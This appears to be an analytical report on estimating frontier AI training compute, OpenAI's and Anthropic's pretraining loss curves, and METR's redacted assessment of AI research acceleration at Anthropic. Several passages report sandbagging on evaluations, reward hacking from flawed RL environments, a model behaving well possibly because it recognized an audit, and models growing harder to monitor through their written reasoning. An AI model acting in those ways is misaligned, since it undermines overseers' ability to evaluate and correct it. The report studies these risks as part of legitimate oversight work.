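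Li used a different kind of evidence, but he tested Claude Fable 5, not Mythos. In a joint system card, Anthropic applies some Mythos 5 results "by extension" to Fable 5, which suggests that the two share an underlying model. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was the same size. Li's range reaches 11.2 trillion parameters, so it doesn't contradict the higher guesses.

The compute estimates are not fully independent, because they all start from Anthropic's supply of chips, and the two with stated assumptions both use a three-month training run. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said most of the company's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Mythos Preview did too, Greenblatt's revised figure is at least 5 times too high and the reply's is at least 13 times too high. But Mythos may well have been an exception, since it was far more capable than the models before it.

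### A test against a later disclosure

Outsiders rarely find out how accurate an estimate was, but DeepSeek-R1 is an exception. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the model and described its training without giving the cost of the RL stage. Epoch AI estimated the stage's compute by multiplying the number of training steps, the questions per step, the answers per question and the length of each answer. It read about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer off DeepSeek's charts. It took the other two figures, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and named this as the biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch arrived at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the main RL stage. It estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million overall, and thought this was equally likely to be too high or too low.

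DeepSeek later published the actual figures in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to create training examples. The total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the amount reported in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Epoch's overall estimate was 3.4 times too high.

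The estimate for the main RL stage alone was about five or six times too high. This was a favorable case, because outsiders knew R1's exact size and had charts of its training.

### What outsiders can estimate

The ratings below are judgments based on these errors. The rating for closed models' training tokens is the least certain. Several developers' EU summaries set a minimum of 10 trillion tokens, but outsiders can estimate a maximum only by dividing an uncertain compute figure by an uncertain parameter count.

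| Quantity | Leading closed models | Open-weight models | Main obstacle for closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 3, if the token count is public | Unknown duration, utilization and share of chips |
| Total parameters | Within a factor of 10 | Exact | Refusals, and few large open models for comparison |
| Training tokens | Within a factor of 10 at best | Exact if published, otherwise not at all | Developers give only a minimum |
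| Data mix | Not at all | Not at all for most models | Developers list only types of source |
| RL share of compute | Not at all | Within a factor of 10, if the developer describes the training | No figures for steps, attempts or answer length |

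## What did OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss curves reveal?

OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic released its own on December 4. Outsiders had not had these figures before. The curves show that both companies' pretrained models kept getting better at predicting text, and that OpenAI's improved several times faster in 2026 than before. Neither curve shows how much training compute each model took, so the causes of the improvement are open to dispute.

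### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI's chart has numbers on both axes. The vertical axis shows each model's loss on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of training. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date or, for an unreleased internal model, the date of the test. The table shows the losses reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by 机器之心, along with any available scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

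| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Suppose a model reads some code and gives the next four correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 60% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693, 0.511 and 2.303, and their average, the loss, is 0.903, about the same as GPT-4o's. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the last token. If a better model gave that token 18% and did no better on the other three, the loss would drop to 0.756, slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's. A fall that looks small on the chart can therefore reflect a large improvement on the hardest tokens.

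Loss also measures compression, because a program can store text in less space if it predicts what comes next. Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits. The test code would take about 1.30 bits per token with GPT-4o's predictions and about 1.10 with GPT-6.2 Astra's, or 16% less. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor, and considers progress on better compressors the key to understanding how AI advances.

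The chart leaves out training compute, parameters and training tokens. Release dates only approximate training dates, because a company may hold a finished model for months. There were probably fewer than 13 separate pretraining runs, since the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close that the three may well share a pretrained base.

### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. He published the losses despite the competitive disadvantage.

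According to 机器之心, loss has four advantages. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do. It may provide warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before RL, so they would learn that a model had crossed a limit before starting a stage of training that might itself be risky.

A limit on loss would also restrain progress from better pretraining methods, which a limit on compute misses. According to thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

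To set a limit, however, developers need to know which abilities appear at which loss. Pachocki wrote, after the fact, that a model at about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart. Unless someone can predict this for the next range, a limit of 0.70 might take effect after some dangerous ability has already appeared, or well before any does.

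### The change of pace in February 2026

METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the internal model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times, and that OpenAI's scores on the capability index did not accelerate as much.

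The first line averages over periods in which loss fell at very different rates. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then hardly moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI back to GPT-4.5's level.

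A reader can allow for this by counting only models that set a new record. Among those models, loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly four times as fast. Progress still accelerated, but by less than METR's central figure, and the change may have been less abrupt than the two lines suggest. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a successor to the internal model would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. At 0.066 a year, it would take about six months.

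If compute had grown at a steady rate and methods had stayed the same, the fall in loss should have slowed. In the curve OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, L = aCᵇ + c, each doubling of compute removes the same share of the loss above the floor c, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. A faster fall therefore means that compute grew faster than before, that methods or data improved, or both.

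OpenAI has not disclosed the constants needed to calculate how much of the 0.115 fall in loss extra compute could explain. For illustration, suppose that b is −0.05 and that training compute grew fourfold a year, or about elevenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The extra compute would then explain 0.100 of the fall if the floor were 0, but only 0.054 if the floor were 0.4, in which case better methods or data would have to explain the rest.

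Cotra and Denain also discussed what other data would help interpret the change. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the most obvious addition, the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, larger training runs would explain the fall in loss. If they lay below it, OpenAI would have found ways to get a lower loss from the same compute.

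### Could the shape of the curve be an artifact?

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which thezvi mentions as a concern. If the chart shows loss per token without a correction, losses from before and after the switch aren't comparable. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens, for a total loss of 910, or 0.910 per token, and the new tokenizer splits it into 950 longer tokens. A model that used the new tokenizer and predicted the file as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 910 / 950 = 0.958 per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.054, instead of the 0.006 on the chart.

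If OpenAI switched to longer tokens without correcting for the change, the flat years would therefore look flatter than they were, and the later acceleration would look greater. The switch would not have caused the fall in 2026, which came long after it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the loss per character, or the number of tokens each tokenizer produces on the test set.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. If the losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.015. The gap of 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra is far too large to be chance on a set of that size, especially since both models were tested on the same tokens. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be chance. A small set may also contain only a few kinds of code, so the curve could be precise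 but unrepresentative. Readers could judge how serious these problems are if OpenAI published the number of tokens and files, with an error range for each model.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. One of Ord's criticisms is that the test set consists of code, which developers have emphasized more when training recent models. The loss might then have fallen quickly because the training data came to resemble the test set, while the models improved more slowly at predicting other text.

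Patel and Han (2026) faced the same problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, on combinations of public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. They judged the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed dataset would not have been a fair way to compare models trained on different data. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better model designs the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, but their result is still a reason to take changes in OpenAI's data seriously as a possible cause of the falling loss.

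The best evidence against Ord's criticism comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which measured 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. Ivanov used only text written after the models' knowledge cutoffs and corrected for their different tokenizers. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. So code is probably a reasonable choice for comparing models in general, though this doesn't rule out an unusual shift toward code at OpenAI in early 2026. OpenAI's losses on ordinary prose, or the share of code in each model's training data, would show whether there was one.

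### Did OpenAI simply resume scaling?

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, suggesting that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. A model code-named Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest training runs take three or four. That left time to apply the accumulated research and scale up in several overlapping steps, using chips acquired in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this account is certain, but considers it the leading explanation and criticizes METR for omitting it.

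The losses fit this account. Apart from GPT-4.5's, they were almost flat for nearly three years, and GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used its backlog of ideas and spare chips, but the fall could continue at the new rate if AI is speeding up the research. The internal model's loss of 0.732 shows that the fall had not stopped by November. Each model's training compute and the dates of the runs would help distinguish the two explanations, but compute alone would not show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

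### Anthropic's curve

Before Anthropic published its pretraining losses, Nathan Calvin suspected that they were in the unredacted version of METR's assessment of the company, though he had no inside information. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released them in reply to Pachocki. His chart goes back to Claude 1 and includes three models that Anthropic had not released. According to 机器之心, the one with the lowest loss is the strongest model in use inside the company.

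| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130, 132.9 and 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
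| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The released models hardly support 机器之心's description of the curve as much steeper in 2026. Their loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from there to Fable 5.2. The steepness comes from the internal models, whose loss fell by 0.013 in three months, or about 0.052 a year, but three points over three months are weak evidence of a trend. Putting both kinds of model on one line also exaggerates the fall, because an internal model appears on the chart as soon as the company has it, while a released model appears only at its launch. The internal model from August already had about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in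 November, not in September as 机器之心 says.

Anthropic's released models therefore show nothing like OpenAI's sevenfold change of pace. This supports gw's explanation, because Anthropic had no comparable stall to recover from. But if the internal models do mark the start of a faster trend, a stall at OpenAI can't explain it.

Kaplan's comments on compute point toward better methods, at least at Anthropic. He wrote that algorithms had improved so quickly that a model's total training compute had become a much poorer guide to its ability than its loss. He thought a developer could even stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. This fits McCandlish's remark about the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models, some of which had pushed the frontier forward. Compute still matters a great deal to the company, which needs it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. McCandlish gave only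 an upper limit on compute, so readers can't plot Anthropic's losses against it either.

### Why only the shapes can be compared

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is more than three times that of Fable 5.2, but Astra is not three times worse at predicting text. The raw numbers are hard to compare because, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains, each company tested its models on its own data and reported the results in its own units. Different units alone could account for a gap of this size. On code that averages 3.2 characters per token, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would be 0.28 per character, almost the same as the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though this match doesn't show that Anthropic measures loss per character.

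Between March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 and by 16% from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Using percentages removes the difference in units, but the two declines still aren't comparable. Some text is harder to predict, however good the model is, and a test set with more of it leaves less room for improvement. The two starting models may also have differed in quality. A reader can still check whether each company's curve bends, when, and by roughly what factor. To show which has the better pretrained model, the companies would have to test on the same text and report the loss per character.

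### What loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His simplest objection is that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from RL. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the capability index despite nearly equal losses. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Reasoning before answering doesn't improve a model's loss either, because the test only measures how well the model predicts the next token of existing text.

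Epoch AI likens its capability index to chess ratings, with benchmarks rated for difficulty and models for ability. A 22-point gap is meaningful on that scale but isn't a fixed amount of intelligence. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so its scores are safer for comparing models from the same company. Among Anthropic's models, capability also didn't track loss closely. The three Claude Sonnets have the same loss, 0.279, but the last scored more than ten points higher than the first. More recently, Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower capability score.

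Epoch AI found that the industry's best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time, so its loss curve alone would not have shown the acceleration.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He fitted a model's capability score as a linear function of its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for closed models, a cap on loss would slow progress to about 52% of its previous speed, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies under a real cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover, so the true slowdown could be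 smaller. He adds that halving the speed of progress might still be worthwhile.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily raise their loss on purpose. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the test data's format diverge from the training data's. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for pretraining loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing one but could otherwise be very capable. To score worse on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the result, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

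Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier RL on smaller pretrained models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains models in thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks, and a flaw in how one of them assigns rewards can teach the model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. Lorica also notes Anthropic's point that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

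In support, Kaplan published the results of an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. Scores for misaligned behavior (lower is better) fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the audit. The comparison also varies the strength of pretraining rather than the amount of RL, so it doesn't directly test whether more RL on a weaker base is worse.

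OpenAI's main worry is that models become harder to monitor as loss falls, because they can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts that finding and acknowledges that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, and he thinks it is riskier to restrict only pretraining while RL continues without limits. Whether he is right depends on whether monitors improve as fast as the models they check, and neither company's loss curve can show that.

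He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). thezvi has called on Google and every other leading developer to publish their losses too. He would prefer figures comparable across companies, but thinks each company's own curve would be a useful start.

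## What happens when an outside evaluator sees the figures and the public does not?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses. A company can instead show its figures to an outside evaluator, who publishes conclusions. Anthropic did this in 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That conclusion answered a question outsiders could not settle with public figures, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

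### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list, which includes measures of pretraining and RL, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

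*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the text. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

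Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result, such as a coding problem with tests. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

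METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. For example, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2. METR thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

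In the interviews, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding each one would take a day or two, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls of staff, the average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A 12-fold gain in personal speed could produce a much smaller gain for the company. For example, if half of a project's time goes to staff work and half to waiting for training runs, making the staff work 12 times faster without shortening the wait would make the whole project only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times faster.

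### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Current rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
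| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because a capability index has no natural unit. If an analyst assumes that the hardest tasks are far apart in difficulty, solving a few more of them counts as a large gain, and recent progress looks fast. Assuming they are close together can remove most of the acceleration. According to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so an analyst can't tell from the scores which is right. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer hard tasks to separate the newest models.

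METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the industry's scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The LessWrong user gw raised a similar possibility about OpenAI's pretraining.

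The public benchmark evidence is therefore consistent with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. METR's judgment of about 2 also draws on evidence that readers cannot see.

### The missing evidence

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and it gave no separate figures for each stage of training. It found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

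The missing material on bottlenecks matters a great deal for forecasts, because a company that doubles its rate of progress might double it again or might soon run short of chips, data or skilled staff. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Readers therefore can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how close each one was.

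According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a greater loss. An honest evaluator can convey most of what a hidden figure shows in one sentence if its meaning is obvious, but when experts who have seen the figures disagree about them, other experts could add something by looking.

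This disagreement is still partly visible in *dprkay's Shortform*, where the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher identified only as L. L's comment now reads "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can tell that L preferred an explanation other than AI, but not what it was or whether METR gave it enough weight when it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

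### One reader's reanalysis of the chart

METR's chart of AECI scores over time includes unreleased models under names such as "Model 3" and "Model 4". dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the chart with different trend lines, and looked for clues to what the unreleased models were.

Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and a score 1.6 to 1.7 points away from it, which is three weeks of progress at a recent trend of about 29 points a year. dprkay took the matching dates and close scores to mean that each pair shares a pretrained model. dprkay also guessed from the timing and the high score that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos series. Outsiders cannot confirm either guess.

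The reanalysis is more useful for judging whether Anthropic's progress sped up for good or made a single jump. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 29 in one year. The rate may have nearly doubled, in which case a forecaster would expect another 29 points the next year. Or a much larger model may have added 14 points once while everything else continued as before, in which case the forecaster would expect only 15.

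Mowshowitz points out that a reader who saw only the public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and no lasting change. That argument is much harder to defend once the internal models are included. An Anthropic system card for a Haiku model gave an estimate of about 1.7, while METR's estimate is 1.9. Mowshowitz attributes the increase to the newer internal models.

dprkay agreed that a jump alone does not fit, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. A new model takes time to affect research, because staff must learn to use it and later models take time to train. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview gave a slope of 1.69. dprkay's tentative conclusion was that METR is right about the current rate, but that the figure was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. dprkay also warned that the error bars are large enough for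 the whole pattern to be noise.

Scores that Anthropic published with its loss curve a month later allow a rough check. If the recent trend is 29 points a year, or 1.9 times the old one, the old trend was about 15.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025. Eight months at the old rate and eight at the new one would give 170.0 by June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 that month. The old rate alone would have given 161. But a jump with a smaller change in slope could produce the same score, so this check supports an acceleration without showing which kind. Anthropic's internal models then gained 10.5 points from August to November, compared with about 7 at a rate of 29 points a year. That fits dprkay's idea that the fastest progress is recent, though three scores are weak evidence.

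dprkay also struggled to reconcile METR's statement about training compute with Mythos Preview's large lead over Claude Opus 4.7. Larger training runs would be the natural explanation for a jump. A chart of compute with a normalized axis could show whether Mythos Preview used more than the trend would predict, without giving any amount in FLOP. Anthropic may still have considered the ratios too revealing.

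### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on the danger that AI will automate AI research. There, Anthropic told the public that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

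METR could read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, that version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

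The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 as 1.97. Readers had little other information at the time. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose guesses about Mythos's training compute appear above, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

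This factor differs from the one in METR's main finding. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, and the speedup may have other causes besides AI. If progress has doubled but would be 1.2 times its past rate without AI, then AI makes it only 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. METR's November result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's August statement was false.

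METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the acceleration assessment, accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing its official position, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

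### From a checklist to employee-like access

METR's access had grown over about a year by the time it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Because a model might deliberately do worse on a test than it can, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" to help it judge whether its results could be trusted. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased the evaluators' confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A checklist requires far less access than a review of internal data, but its reliability depends on the company's answers.

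METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had shown METR the redacted passages, so METR could judge the redactions as well as the argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to passages missing from the public version.

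METR was more critical of the February 2026 risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

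METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key areas. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Someone who read only that METR "agreed" with the report would therefore have missed the more useful finding. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the internal tests and monitoring results behind the section.

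In May 2026 METR extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

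The terms changed again in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether.

| METR publication | What METR saw | Company's rights | What Anthropic or the others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Approve disclosure of non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted |
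| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, documents and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the text in the misalignment review, yet it removed nothing. METR had far deeper access in the acceleration assessment, and readers saw a much smaller share of the important evidence. A company has more to protect when an evaluator sees more, and evidence about what speeds up research can also help a rival.

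In all three cases, METR said how redactions affected its conclusions. Without those statements, a reader of the acceleration assessment might assume that the benchmark scores were all of METR's evidence, and a reader of the misalignment review might wrongly suspect undisclosed redactions.

### How much must readers take on trust?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for this approach, as the company's earlier reports did. It treats details of compute and training as commercially sensitive. Anthropic said that instead of publishing such details, it would give METR "employee-like access" and let METR publish evidence and conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

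An outside evaluator who sees a company's figures can give the public facts that the company would not publish in full. For example, METR was able to look at the compute figures and report that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, without publishing the figures.

METR's finances give readers some reason to trust it. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though the company supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

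METR depends more on companies for access than for money. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent, but no evaluator can do this work unless the company gives it access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect future access. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But the episode shows that Anthropic could decide what METR assessed, as well as which findings became public.

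METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic counts in its favor. It criticized the argument in the February report and questioned the company's position on the early warning threshold in the August one, but it accepted the overall risk rating both times. Readers who can't see the private evidence can't tell whether Anthropic was right or METR was too lenient.

Writing in a personal capacity six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) proposed a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies, and other developers can learn which safety practices work. She accepted that some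 redactions are unavoidable, and cited METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a report close to her ideal.

The acceleration assessment falls well short of that standard. Readers have to trust both METR's account of what it saw and its interpretation, even though the team was not unanimous. METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR chose its own methods and had no financial stake in the answer, so its conclusion still deserves more weight than Anthropic's word alone, though less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

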